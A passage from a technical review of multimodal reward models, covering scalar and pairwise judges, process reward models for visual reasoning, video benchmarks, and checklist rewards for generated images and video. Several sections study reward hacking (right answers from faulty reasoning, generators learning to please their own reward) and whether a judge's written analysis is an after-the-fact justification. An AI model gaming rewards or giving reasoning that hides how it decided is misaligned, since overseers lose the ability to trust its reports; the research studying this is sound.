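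For safety, the evidence mostly supports the explanation that the scalar model lacked data. A scalar model trained only on MMPR scored 97.7 per cent on the safety pairs, and one trained only on Tulu-3, a text dataset, scored 94.7. But a lack of data doesn't explain why the scalar model in the table fell below chance when the VLM scored 77.6 without preference training. Training pairs that reward detailed, helpful answers may have taught the scalar model to prefer a definite answer even when the correct answer is "unclear". The finished BaseReward scored 81.5.

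The coding results fit this explanation less well. R1-Reward had the same pairs as the scalar model but scored 79.6 per cent. Prior knowledge alone can't explain that score either, since the VLM scored 59.6 without preference training and R1-Reward scored 57.4 before reinforcement learning. Practice in reasoning about other questions seems to have improved its judgement of code. A scalar model might still match it with enough coding pairs, but Zhang and colleagues didn't train one on a dedicated coding dataset, and their final model scored 50.3, about chance.

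Safety and coding account for about 70 per cent of the gap on Multimodal RewardBench. Without them, R1-Reward would still lead the scalar model by 79.2 to 71.9. Much of this lead comes from general correctness, where R1-Reward scores 77.5 and the scalar model 65.1. BaseReward had about 14 times as many pairs and scored 65.7 there, so adding more data of these kinds hardly helped.

More data did close the gap on hallucinations. BaseReward scored 92.2 per cent on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, compared with 85.7 for R1-Reward. A scalar model trained only on RLAIF-V's 83,000 pairs scored 92.4. A scalar model with the right training pairs therefore looks like the better choice for spotting invented objects.

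There are two reasons to be careful with the table. R1-Reward learned from GPT-4o's analyses as well as from the labels, so it received more supervision than the scalar model. Results also vary between runs or evaluations. Elsewhere in the same paper, a scalar model trained on the R1-Reward pairs scores 57.2 on coding instead of 49.3.

### Fifty-six judgements for eight answers

A scalar model needs eight passes to score eight answers. R1-Reward only compares pairs, so when Zhang and colleagues used it to rank eight answers during reinforcement learning, they ran every ordered pair, which takes 8 × 7 = 56 judgements. Each answer's reward was the sum of its results against the other seven:

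$$R(y_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} S(y_i, y_j)$$

The number of judgements grows roughly with the square of the group size. Sixteen answers need 240 judgements, and the 64 that DeepSeek sampled per prompt in its GRPO experiments would need 4,032. Majority voting over 15 samples would multiply these totals by 15.

Each judgement is also slower because the model has to write an analysis. In the VL-MDR speed test, generative reward models took 1.1 to 1.5 seconds per pair on one GPU, assuming one judgement per pair, while Skywork-VL Reward took about 0.3 seconds per answer. At those speeds, ranking eight answers would take 64 to 84 seconds with a generative model and 2.5 seconds with Skywork-VL Reward. Running many judgements in parallel would shorten both times, but Zhang and colleagues still found that much of the training time with R1-Reward was spent waiting for rewards.

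Some ways of using a pairwise judge require fewer judgements. With eight answers, judging each pair in only one order takes 28 judgements, and comparing every answer with a single reference answer takes eight. A knockout tournament takes seven, which is enough for best-of-N because only the winner matters. These methods give the judge fewer chances to correct a mistake, and judging each pair only once leaves the results exposed to position bias.

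The BaseReward paper says that R1-Reward is highly sensitive to the order of the answers and the wording of the prompt, but it gives no figures. R1-Reward's training data placed the better answer first half the time, so always choosing "1" would have been right only half the time. The model could still have learned to choose "1" whenever it was unsure. A judge that recognises the better answer in 60 per cent of pairs and picks the first answer in the rest would be 80 per cent accurate if the order is random, yet swapping the answers would change which one it prefers in 40 per cent of pairs.

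Judging each pair in both orders exposes these flips. In the 56-judgement scheme, each answer in a flipped pair wins once, so neither gains an advantage. A scalar model doesn't need this protection because it scores each answer alone. Its rankings are also always consistent, whereas a pairwise judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Is the written reasoning how the model decided?

A written analysis could be a justification for a verdict the model would have reached anyway, rather than a record of how it reached that verdict. Zhang and colleagues saw analyses contradict verdicts in training, which shows that the verdict does not always follow from the analysis. Their consistency reward makes open contradictions rarer, but a model can earn it just as easily by writing an analysis to fit a verdict it would have given anyway. The checker compares only the analysis and the verdict, so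 it can't detect when this happens.

Wang and colleagues report that UnifiedReward-Think, once it has learned to reason, also outperforms existing reward models when it gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning. They attribute this to implicit reasoning. If they are right, much of what determines the verdict may happen in the hidden states and never appear in the text.

In one example that *MSRL* presents as a success, the model's verdict may be right, but its stated reason conflicts with its own feedback. The question is what protects a building from the people outside, and both answers name a barrier or fence. The feedback criticises answer A for speculating about construction work, but a few lines later the comparison favours A for avoiding unnecessary assumptions.

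Some evidence suggests that written text can influence a judgement. MM-RLHF-Reward became far more accurate when it received the annotators' reasons, so its scoring head does use the critique. But the head also has access to the image and the answer, so it could give a low score for a reason the critique doesn't mention.

Editing the analysis would be a more direct test. A developer could change "there is no knife on the table" to "there is a knife on the table", let the model continue from that point, and see whether the verdict changes. If the verdict rarely changed, the analysis would be a poor guide to why the model chose one answer over the other, though a developer could still check each claim in it against the photograph.

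## Scoring each step of visual reasoning

A model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. *Offline-Online Curriculum RL for Multimodal Reasoning* (Deng, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that asks for the area of a parallelogram with sides AB = 6 and BC = 9 and an angle B of 30 degrees. MiniCPM, an open VLM, first calculated the diagonal AC with Pythagoras' theorem, as if angle B were a right angle. It then gave half of 9 × 6 × sin 30° as 27 instead of 13.5. The parallelogram's area happens to be 27, so MiniCPM chose the right option.

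A verifier that checks only the final answer would give this solution full marks, and a scalar reward model's single number couldn't show where the solution went wrong. A process reward model scores each step, so it can give the diagonal a low score even though the final answer is right.

### Labels from sampled continuations

Training a process reward model requires a label for every reasoning step. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and its university partners generated these labels automatically for VisualPRM, an 8B model. They labeled each step by measuring how often a vision-language model could still reach the right answer from there (Wang, Gao and colleagues, *VisualPRM*, 2025).

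The team took questions from MMPR and had InternVL2.5 models write four solutions to each, divided into at most 12 steps. For every step, a VLM received the image, the question and the solution so far, and finished the solution 16 times. The step's rate is

$$mc_i = \frac{\text{continuations with the correct final answer}}{\text{continuations sampled}},$$

and the step counts as correct if $mc_i > 0$, so one success in 16 is enough.

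Suppose another solution to the parallelogram question also treats angle B as a right angle. The counts below are invented.

| Step | Correct continuations | Rate | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "The sides are 6 and 9, and angle B is 30°." | 14 of 16 | 0.875 | correct |
| 2. "AB is perpendicular to BC, so the height is 6." | 2 of 16 | 0.125 | correct |
| 3. "The area is 9 × 6 = 54." | 0 of 16 | 0 | incorrect |
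| 4. "The answer is 54." | 0 of 16 | 0 | incorrect |

The labels show that the solution failed, but they place the error in the wrong step. The misreading is in step 2, which is labeled correct because two continuations went back to the 30-degree angle and found the true height of 3.

Labelling a step by the change in the rate would catch this, since the rate falls from 0.875 to 0.125 at step 2. Wang and colleagues tried it, and the resulting model was worse at both judging steps and choosing answers. They attribute this to noise in the rates. With 16 continuations, a rate near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.125, so small changes from one step to the next are often due to chance.

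The VisualPRM400K dataset has about 400,000 solutions and 2 million steps, and roughly 10 per cent of the steps are labelled incorrect. VisualPRM learns to predict "+" or "−" for each step from the image, the question and the solution up to that point. The probability of "+" is the step's score, and the solution's score is the average over all its steps.

Averaging step scores can hide a serious error. A ten-step solution with nine scores of 0.95 and one of 0.1 averages 0.865, which beats a solution that scores 0.85 throughout. Using the lowest score would prevent this, but when VisualPRM chose among eight answers, it gave slightly lower accuracy, 40.4 per cent compared with 41.1 per cent with averaging. Using the highest score gave 35.9 per cent, because most solutions open with a safe step that scores close to 1.

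### A test labelled by people

Wang and colleagues built VisualProcessBench to test step judgements directly. It has 2,866 solutions that leading VLMs, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote for questions from five benchmarks. Human annotators marked 16,585 steps as correct, 7,691 as incorrect and 2,674 as neutral, meaning they contained no reasoning or new information. They marked every error, not only the first, because newer models sometimes correct themselves partway through.

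Thirteen annotators labeled the steps in three days, at a cost of about $37 per person per day. They averaged roughly 690 steps each per day, or about 40 seconds per step in an eight-hour day. The authors reviewed about a tenth of the samples, but some doubtful labels remain. In one published example, annotators marked as incorrect the statement that a range is the maximum minus the minimum.

The test uses macro F1, which averages a model's F1 scores for correct and incorrect steps. For each label, F1 combines precision (the share of steps given that label that deserve it) with recall (the share of steps deserving that label that receive it). Because both F1 scores count equally, a model can't do well by approving every step. InternVL2.5-8B comes close to approving every step and scores 76.8 on correct steps, 19.2 on incorrect ones and 48.0 overall. VisualPRM scores 62.0 overall, compared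 with 60.3 for GPT-4o and 62.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Random guessing scores about 50, so none of these models judges individual steps dependably.

### Choosing among sampled answers

Even weak step scores can help select an answer, because a solution gives several chances to notice a problem. Wang and colleagues compared VisualPRM with majority voting, which keeps the most common final answer, and with a whole-answer reward model trained on nearly the same data with one label per solution. The table shows InternVL2.5-8B's average accuracy, in per cent, on seven reasoning benchmarks. The model scores 32.8 with a single answer.

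| Selection method | 8 answers | 32 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 38.8 | 41.0 | 40.9 |
| Whole-answer reward model | 39.7 | 40.0 | 39.7 |
| VisualPRM | 41.2 | 42.7 | 44.0 |

Voting alone provides 6.0 of the 8.4 points gained with eight answers, so most of that gain doesn't depend on step scores. VisualPRM's lead over whole-answer scoring grows from 1.5 points with eight answers to 4.3 with 128. The whole-answer model gains nothing from the extra samples, probably because a larger pool also contains more wrong answers that it scores too highly. With MiniCPM-V2.6 as the policy, though, VisualPRM's lead grows only from 1.7 to 2.2 points. Voting can also beat VisualPRM on individual benchmarks, as it does on DynaMath by 22.6 to 19.4 when InternVL2.5-8B generates 128 answers.

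VisualPRM can also help models much larger than itself. Using it to choose among eight answers raised InternVL2.5-78B's score from 46.0 to 51.9 per cent, and the 26B and 38B versions gained 8.9 and 6.3 points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained less, at 3.7 points.

### Recoverable steps and true steps

The main objection to continuation counts is that they measure whether a model can still reach the right answer, not whether the step is correct. *SCAN* (2025) traces the problem to mistakes by the model that writes the continuations. *Beyond the First Error* (2025), on text-only mathematics, describes how a correct step looks wrong if every continuation fails, and a wrong step looks correct if a later step repairs it.

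VisualPRM400K appears to contain cases of the first kind. One question asks for the date in a letter that contains "11/20". The first step only states a plan, yet its rate is 0.0625. A later step that reads "11/20" as November 20 has a rate of 0.5625, but the final answer "11/20" has a rate of 0. The answer key may have given the date in another form.

Wang and colleagues tried requiring more than one success, but VisualPRM's score on VisualProcessBench fell from 62.0 to 60.7 with a cut-off of 0.125 and to 60.2 with 0.25. A higher cut-off catches more mistakes like step 2 in the table, but it also marks correct steps in hard problems as wrong.

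Leaving out doubtful examples seems to work better. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), a team from American and Singaporean universities, studied a later version of the dataset with 3.17 million steps in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*. They favoured solutions that contain both correct and incorrect steps and whose correct steps have high rates. InternVL2.5-8B performed as well when trained on the top 10 per cent by this measure as when trained on the full dataset.

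VRPRM, a later model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also leaves out doubtful labels. Chen, Yue and colleagues (2025) label a step correct if its rate is at least 0.75 and incorrect if it is 0.125 or lower, and they don't train on steps in between. Under this rule, the misreading in step 2 of the example counts as incorrect.

VRPRM also reasons before scoring, writing one analysis of the whole solution and then giving each step a 0 or a 1. Its training began with about 5,500 step labels accompanied by analyses from Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese VLM, followed by GRPO on 40,000 solutions with step labels but no written analyses. The GRPO reward depended mainly on how well the model's scores matched the labels.

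VRPRM scores 69.2 on VisualProcessBench, and VisualPRM scores 62.2 in the same table. Without the written analysis, VRPRM scores 65.5, so the analysis accounts for about half of the lead. The rest could come from the cleaner labels, reinforcement learning or a newer backbone, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. VRPRM also receives the complete solution before scoring any step, while VisualPRM receives only the steps so far. Later steps can reveal an earlier mistake, but a model designed to score finished solutions is less suited to guiding one that is still being written.

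### Sound steps from a misread figure

Step 3 of the example multiplies 9 by 6 correctly, but the 6 comes from a misread angle. Whether such a step is correct depends on what the label means, and VisualProcessBench doesn't make that clear. Its annotators accepted 54 + 32 = 86 in a solution that had already chosen the wrong numbers to add. Another solution misread where a curve crosses the axis, and they rejected the next step, which compared those values with the roots of another function.

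Gui, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *RelPRM*, separate the two questions. The team, from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the social media company Xiaohongshu, generates pictures with a program that records where every object is. The program checks claims about the picture against the scene, and checks later operations against the values stated in earlier steps. Multiplying 9 by 6 can therefore be valid even though the height is wrong. The program checks the final answer separately.

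They also found that VisualPRM is much better at checking arithmetic than at checking what a figure shows. For each of 100 VisualProcessBench questions, they wrote a calculation step and a step describing a visual relation, each in a correct and an incorrect version. VisualPRM scored the correct version higher in 95 of the calculation pairs but only 64 of the relation pairs. Guessing would get about 50 of each. In one question about a triangle, changing 20 cos 60° = 10 to 11 lowered the calculation step's score from 0.818 to 0.037, but wrongly calling the side next to the marked angle "opposite" raised the relation step's score from 0.924 to 0.963.

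The team continued training VisualPRM on 108,000 generated images with about 1.67 million step labels, mixed with examples from VisualPRM400K. The resulting model, RelPRM, also learns from pairs of images. The program might move a square R so that "E is left of R" becomes false, while the wording of the step stays the same. The loss for such a pair is

$$\ell = \max\big(0,\; 1 - (z_{\text{true}} - z_{\text{false}})\big),$$

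where $z$ is the log-odds that RelPRM gives to the step being correct. If $z$ is 2.0 for the image where the claim is true and 1.8 for the other, the loss is 0.8, and it disappears once the gap reaches 1. A model that ignores the image gives both the same score and can't avoid this loss. Another loss keeps the score stable when an edit doesn't affect the claim.

RelPRM ranked 82 of the relation pairs and 97 of the calculation pairs correctly, and raised the VisualProcessBench score from 62.0 to 66.2. Training on the program's labels without the extra losses gave 63.2, so the labels alone account for only part of the improvement. When RelPRM was used to choose among eight InternVL2.5-8B answers, the score rose less, from 41.2 to 42.7 per cent. The generated pictures cover positions, sizes, rankings and connections between objects, so they help less with photographs or medical scans.

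### The cost of sampling

Building VisualPRM400K took sixteen continuations for each of 2 million steps, or about 32 million in total. In *Beyond the First Error*, sampling eight continuations for each of nearly a million steps took about 23,040 GPU hours on Nvidia A100s. At the same rate, VisualPRM400K would have taken about 92,000 hours, but this is only a rough estimate because the models and problems differ.

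Li and colleagues' selection method cuts training computation by 95.5 per cent but does not reduce the labelling work, because it needs the continuation counts to choose the examples. *MM-PRM* (2025) uses tree search to get more than 700,000 step labels from 10,000 school mathematics problems. RelPRM's program needs no continuations for its new labels, but it works only for scenes it can generate.

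Developers can also reuse a public dataset instead of each building one from scratch. VRPRM and RelPRM are both trained on versions of VisualPRM400K, so they may inherit its labelling errors.

### Counting right answers with faulty reasoning

Deng and colleagues, mainly at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, use continuation counts to find which steps matter most. They add the steps of a reference solution one at a time and sample 16 answers after each. If $a$ is the success rate before a step and $b$ is the rate after it, the step's importance is

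$$K = b \log\frac{b}{a} + (1-b)\log\frac{1-b}{1-a}.$$

A step that raises the rate from 4 in 16 to 12 in 16 scores 0.55 (using natural logarithms), while one that raises it from 12 to 13 scores 0.01. A drop from 12 to 4 would get the same score as the rise from 4 to 12, so the method relies on the reference steps being correct. The team uses GRPO to train the policy to continue from just before the most important steps, and reselects those steps as the policy improves. The reward depends on the final answer, the format and whether the next step contains a key phrase from the reference.

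To see whether this reduced lucky answers, the team took 500 samples from each of four benchmarks, and ten experts independently reviewed each one. A sample counted as reward hacking if more than half of the experts agreed that the final answer was right but the reasoning contained clear errors, contradictions or shortcuts. The new model's rate of reward hacking was lower than that of Vision-R1 and R1-OneVision, two other reasoning VLMs, by an average of 4.7 per cent on MathVista, 3.3 on ChartQA, 2.5 on ScienceQA and 3.0 on MME.

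Deng and colleagues don't give the rates, so we can't tell how common such answers are. If the differences are in percentage points, 2.5 points is only about 12 samples in 500. For two separate sets of 500 answers with rates near 10 per cent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.9 points, so the smaller reductions could be due to chance. However, all the differences are in the same direction, and fewer right answers can't explain them on the first three benchmarks, where the new model was also more accurate than both of the others. The result supports rewarding intermediate steps, but the rewards in this study came from matching phrases in reference solutions, not from a process reward model.

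## Scoring video answers and generated images and videos

Some reward models score a text answer about a video, much as they would score an answer about a photograph. Others score an image or video that a model has generated from a text prompt. Scoring an answer mostly means checking whether the video supports it. Generated images and videos have no recording to be checked against. Thousands of different clips could suit the prompt "a hand puts a blue cup on a kitchen table", and people choose among them partly by how they look and move.

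### What video adds

A reward model receives only a sample of a video's frames. A five-minute clip at 30 frames per second has 9,000 frames, so a model that accepts at most 180 gets one every 1.7 seconds. For an hour-long video, it gets one every 20 seconds. If something happens between two sampled frames, the model has no direct way to tell a correct description of it from an invented one.

The order of events also matters. Suppose a video shows a hand putting a blue cup on a table, and then an orange rolling off. One answer describes the events in that order and another reverses them. No single frame contradicts either answer, so the reward model has to use the order of the frames.

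Little preference data covers these problems. Only three of the 17 sources for IXC-2.5-Reward's new pairs contain video, and MM-RLHF has more than five times as many questions about images as about video. *MSRL* describes video preference data as scarce and noisy.

### Twenty-five pairs

The video scores on MM-RLHF-RewardBench look high, but they are based on only 25 pairs, according to *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2026). IXC-2.5-Reward scores 88 per cent (22 pairs ranked correctly), R1-Reward scores 72 per cent (18 pairs), and BaseReward scores between 88 and 96 per cent depending on the version. These scores are all multiples of four, which is consistent with a 25-pair test.

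With so few pairs, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are roughly 70 to 96 for IXC-2.5-Reward and 52 to 86 for R1-Reward. These intervals are too narrow because they treat the pairs as independent. *VideoRewardBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports only ten distinct questions behind the pairs, so a model that misreads one clip could get two or three pairs wrong. The test suggests that IXC-2.5-Reward does better than chance on this kind of question, but its results can't be used to rank the models.

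### Results on 1,563 pairs

VideoRewardBench, from the University of Science and Technology of China and Huawei, has 1,563 pairs of chosen and rejected answers about 1,482 videos of up to ten minutes. For short-answer, knowledge and reasoning questions, Zhang and colleagues removed those that a strong model could answer without the video and those that Qwen2-VL-7B could answer with it. The second filter makes the test harder than ordinary use. Chosen answers average 103 words and rejected answers 105. The table gives accuracy in per cent for six of the 28 models.

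| Model | Long descriptions | Short answers | Knowledge | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.7 | 55.9 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 62.7 | 63.6 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 65.7 | 49.2 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 80.1 | 60.5 |
| UnifiedReward | 67.1 | 48.2 | 50.4 | 45.3 | 71.2 | 56.6 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 73.5 | 51.3 | 56.3 | 52.2 | 38.7 | 53.4 |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | 59.4 | 37.0 | 44.1 | 52.2 | 65.2 | 51.2 |
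| R1-Reward | 36.0 | 40.0 | 37.8 | 30.6 | 47.9 | 39.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general VLM from Google, had the highest overall score of the 28. IXC-2.5-Reward scored 88 per cent on the small test but only 53.4 here, largely because of the safety pairs. In each of these, one answer gives in to an attempt to draw out harmful content and the other doesn't. IXC-2.5-Reward failed to rank the safe answer higher in 61 per cent of them, which is a serious problem for anyone training a video model with it. Without the safety pairs, it would lead Skywork-VL Reward by 57.7 to 54.9.

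R1-Reward's 39.0 is well below chance and 15.6 points below its backbone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to weak transfer from images to video. But Skywork-VL Reward also learned from images and text, and it beats Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 5.9 points, so missing video data can't be the whole explanation. R1-Reward may sometimes have failed to produce a usable verdict, for example by running out of space before finishing its analysis. Taking the majority of nine sampled verdicts instead of one raised its score by 14.3 points.

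More frames helped some judges but not all. LLaVA-Critic-72B, a generative reward model, improved from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent as the input grew from one frame to 64. Skywork-VL Reward's accuracy fluctuated with few frames and then levelled off, while MM-RLHF-Reward's fell slightly before stabilising. Qwen2.5-VL-72B lost 6 points on safety when the input grew from two frames to 64.

### Making video pairs automatically

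Wei and colleagues, from South China University of Technology, the University of Hong Kong and elsewhere, built 35,000 video pairs without human labels. Two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B each answered every question four times, and a small language model checked the final answers against the answer key. A larger VLM then discarded answers whose reasoning didn't support their conclusion. This removes some lucky answers, but not those that reach the right conclusion through consistent reasoning about something the video doesn't show.

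The team combined these pairs with 210,000 image pairs to train a scalar model, VideoDRM, and a generative one, VideoGRM. On VideoRewardBench, VideoDRM scored 64.7 per cent and VideoGRM scored 64.6 per cent. Both scores are about a point above Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but the gap is too small to call a lead.

Wei and colleagues also made their own benchmark, VURB, with 2,100 pairs of long reasoned answers. VideoDRM scored 63.8 per cent on it, compared with 62.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 58.9 for Skywork-VL Reward. Two Qwen3-VL models generated both VideoDRM's video training answers and some of the benchmark's answers, which may have helped VideoDRM.

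VURB also treats scalar and pairwise models differently. A pairwise judge gives eight verdicts on each pair, with the order of the answers swapped at random, and passes only if it picks the right answer more than four times, so a tie counts as a failure. A pairwise judge that guessed every time would score about 36 per cent, whereas a scalar model that guessed would score 50. R1-Reward's 49.8 on this test is poor but above chance, although the team's comparison with a 50 per cent baseline implies otherwise.

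When VideoDRM was trained on the video pairs alone, its accuracy on long videos was 51.7 per cent, close to chance. Adding the image pairs raised this to 62.2 per cent but lowered accuracy on general clips from 67.5 to 65.6 per cent. The automatic video pairs may include too few long videos, though the team didn't test that.

### A checklist for generated pictures

Scoring a generated video requires several judgements, because a video can match its prompt but show a cup that changes shape, or look beautiful but ignore half the prompt. *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from Tsinghua University and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), splits scoring into yes-or-no questions, 61 for images and 64 for videos.

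The video questions cover nine dimensions: prompt match, composition, visual quality, fidelity, safety, stability, motion, physics, and preservation (whether objects keep their shape). Many come in graded sets, such as whether an object's motion is "highly dynamic" and whether it is "not static". Annotators answered the questions for 48,000 images and 33,000 videos, giving about five million answers, and agreed with each other about 89 per cent of the time. The team then fine-tuned two VLMs, one for images and one for videos, to give the same answers.

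VisionReward adds up the weights of the questions that its VLM answers with "yes":

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and $w_i$ is the weight of question *i*. To find the video weights, Xu and colleagues collected human preferences on 1,795 pairs of videos and fitted the Bradley–Terry model to them by logistic regression. Prompt match accounts for about 37 per cent of the total video weight. Unlike a scalar model's score, this score comes from answers that a developer can read.

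Suppose the prompt is "a hand puts a blue cup on a kitchen table". In clip A, the hand puts the cup down, but the cup warps as it moves. In clip B, the cup looks sharp but doesn't move, and the hand rests beside it. The weights below are from VisionReward. The answers are invented, and both clips get the same answers to every other question.

| Question | Weight | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|---|
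| Does the video meet all the prompt's requirements? | 0.954 | yes | no |
| Does it meet most of them? | 0.252 | yes | yes |
| Is the object's movement completely realistic? | 0.439 | no | yes |
| Are the details very refined? | 0.429 | no | yes |
| Is the image quality very stable? | 0.269 | no | yes |
| Does the object keep its shape perfectly? | 0.184 | no | yes |
| Is the object's motion dynamic? | 0 | yes | no |
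| **Score on these questions** | | **1.206** | **1.573** |

VisionReward gives B a probability of about 0.59 of being preferred, even though B never shows the action in the prompt. The scores differ by only 0.367, so a weight of 0.5 on the last question would have reversed the result.

All four questions about object motion have a weight of zero. Their correlations with human preference were slightly negative, and the team set negative weights to zero during the regression. People may have disliked motion in these clips because the generators of the time distorted moving objects. If so, the weights don't reflect a general dislike of motion and could be wrong for better generators.

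The four video safety questions also have zero weight, so harmful content doesn't lower a video's score, and a developer would need a separate safety check. Their correlation with preference was exactly zero, probably because almost every clip in the sample was safe.

The individual answers aren't very reliable either. The VLM was right 43 per cent of the time on whether image quality is very stable, and 37 per cent on whether a video fully obeys the laws of physics. The first question still has a weight of 0.269. Readable reasons make VisionReward easier to inspect, but any given reason may be wrong.

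VisionReward's total score does better than many of its parts. On the video pairs of MonetBench, the team's own benchmark, VisionReward agreed with people 72.1 per cent of the time when ties were left out, compared with 62.5 per cent for the next best model. Those clips come from the same three generators as most of its training videos, which probably helped. On GenAI-Bench, it scored 74.4 per cent, slightly below the 75.4 per cent of PickScore, an image reward model. Xu and colleagues point out that GenAI-Bench clips last about two seconds and MonetBench clips six, so single frames may be enough to judge the shorter ones.

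### Training a video generator with the checklist

Xu and colleagues used VisionReward to choose DPO pairs for CogVideoX-2B, an open video generator. CogVideoX makes a video by removing random noise step by step, so the probability of a finished video is hard to compute. A version of DPO for such models uses the error in removing noise instead. Training reduces this error on the chosen video relative to the rejected one, with a fixed copy of the generator as the baseline.

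The generator made four videos for each of about 22,000 prompts. The team kept a pair only if one video scored at least as high as the other on every dimension, which left about 9,400 pairs. The two cup clips wouldn't qualify, because A matches the prompt better and B is more stable. The team calls this Multi-Dimensional Preference Optimization (MPO), which is different from Mixed Preference Optimization, also abbreviated MPO.

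On the larger CogVideoX-5B, with 5,000 pairs for each method, choosing pairs by total score lowered the prompt-match score from 1.733 to 1.697, while the stricter rule raised it to 1.766. Both methods lowered the motion score, from 0.053 to 0.034 with the total score and to 0.042 with the stricter rule.

These figures could understate the loss of motion. The motion score measures only camera movement because the object-motion questions have no weight. A generator could therefore learn to keep objects still without lowering its motion score, and the stricter rule wouldn't prevent that.

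VisionReward also produced these scores, so they partly show that the generator learned to score well on the reward it was trained with. VBench, a separate benchmark, and human raters provide more independent evidence. On VBench, CogVideoX-2B's score for prompts with several objects rose from 68.4 to 71.5, and its score for scenes from 55.6 to 57.6. Human raters preferred its videos to those of the same generator trained with VideoScore, an older reward model.

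### One judge for several editing tasks

ByteDance's *OneReward* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B to compare two edited images and answer whether the first is better. Each prompt names the editing task and one criterion, so the model judges criteria separately instead of adding up a checklist. The criteria for filling in or extending an image are prompt match, consistency with the surroundings, structure and aesthetics. The only criterion for removing an object is removal quality. OneReward handles still images, so it has no criterion for motion.

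For OneReward, annotators chose the best and worst of several images separately for each criterion, so an image could win on prompt match and lose on aesthetics. On held-out pairs, its accuracy was 80 to 84 per cent for prompt match and 85 per cent for object removal, but 71 to 75 per cent for the other criteria.

To train Seedream 3.0 Fill, an image editor, the team compared each new image with one from a frozen copy of the starting model. The reward is the probability that OneReward answers "yes, the new image is better", and the loss is

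$$\mathcal{L} = \max(0,\; \lambda - P(\text{yes})).$$

If $\lambda$ were 0.9, a probability of 0.6 would give a loss of 0.3, and any probability above 0.9 would give no loss. This cap reduces the incentive for reward hacking. PPO and GRPO use only the value of a reward, but the team backpropagates the gradient through the reward model into the image, which indicates how to change the image. The loss is averaged over the task's criteria, so a gain on one criterion can offset a decline on another.

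Forty raters found 69.0 per cent of Seedream's filled images usable, compared with 52.1 per cent for the best competing product, and 82.2 per cent of its object removals, compared with 74.0 per cent. But Seedream had the lowest style-consistency ratings in both image-extension tests. Comparisons with other companies' products depend on the underlying generator as well as the reward training, so Gong and colleagues also compared Seedream with and without OneReward training. Raters favoured the trained version on every task.

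### Training on answers and generated pictures together

UnifiedReward learns from judgements of text answers about images and videos, and from judgements of generated images and videos. Both tasks require relating words to pictures, so training on one might improve the other. *MSRL* compares UnifiedReward and its reasoning successor, UnifiedReward-Think, with VisionReward. One of its tests, VideoGen-RewardBench from Kuaishou's VideoReward project, has 26,500 pairs of generated videos that people ranked on several criteria. Wang and colleagues use the rankings for overall quality. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

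| Reward model | Answers about video (ShareGPTVideo) | Generated images (GenAI-Bench) | Generated videos (GenAI-Bench) | Generated videos (VideoGen-RewardBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionReward | not tested | 66.4 | 73.1 | 68.2 |
| UnifiedReward | 72.6 | 70.9 | 77.2 | 79.3 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 81.0 | 72.5 | 82.3 | 80.5 |
| Generative model, multimodal pairs only | 80.6 | 70.2 | 68.3 | 78.2 |
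| MSRL, 8B | 85.5 | 75.7 | 81.4 | 80.1 |

UnifiedReward beats VisionReward on all three tests of generated images and videos, with an 11.1-point lead on VideoGen-RewardBench. This doesn't show how much joint training helped, because the two models also differ in backbone and training data. A fair test would train the same VLM twice, once on generated images and videos alone and once with text answers added. The last two rows don't isolate the effect of joint training either, since both models learned from a mixture of tasks. They do suggest that preferences from text can help with video, though the gain is 13.1 points on one test of generated videos and only 1.9 on the other.

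The evidence for UnifiedReward on video answers is weaker than it looks in the table. On VideoRewardBench it scores only 1.4 points more than the VLM it builds on. UnifiedReward-Think scores 81.0 per cent on ShareGPTVideo but 54.4 on VideoRewardBench, slightly less than the same VLM scores without reward training.

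## Which visual errors the reward models catch and miss

A reward model with good average accuracy can still miss particular kinds of visual mistake. Suppose a photograph shows a bowl of three oranges on a kitchen table. A blue cup printed with the word "TEA" stands to the right of the bowl, near the bottom of the photograph. The accompanying table lists six ways an answer could get this scene wrong, each with the closest error tag that Li and colleagues used in VL-RewardBench.

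| Error | Example | Tag in VL-RewardBench | Pairs with that tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented object | "There is a bread knife by the bowl." | existence | 531 |
| Wrong attribute | "The cup is green." | visual attribute | 69 |
| Wrong count | "The bowl holds four oranges." | counting | 60 |
| Wrong relation | "The cup is to the left of the bowl." | recognition | 184 in total |
| Misread text | "The cup says SEA." | recognition | (same 184) |
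| Wrong location | "The cup is at the top of the photograph." | recognition | (same 184) |

The recognition tag covers errors about how two objects relate and where a single object is in the image, along with misread text, scenes and faces, so it can't show whether a judge is worse at reading labels or at telling left from right. The counting results are also imprecise, because with 60 pairs the standard error is about 6.5 points for a judge scoring near 50 per cent.

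*Learning What Matters* offers some evidence on individual error types in the training data for its reward model, VL-MDR. The VLMs that labelled the training pairs produced ties on 18.3 per cent of comparisons about location, 17.4 per cent of those about counting and 4.7 per cent of those about a single object's attributes. The paper treats ties as a sign of difficulty, though two answers can also tie because both are right. Either way, a reward model has fewer clear labels to learn from for location and counting.

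### Failing to see and failing to reason

Li and colleagues conclude that perception limits VLM judges more than reasoning does. They prompted general VLMs to act as judges and measured each one's error rate on each type of pair. GPT-4o-mini failed on 67.9 per cent of the existence pairs, and Qwen2-VL-7B failed on 80.9 per cent of the recognition pairs. The average error rate on reasoning pairs was 41.8 per cent.

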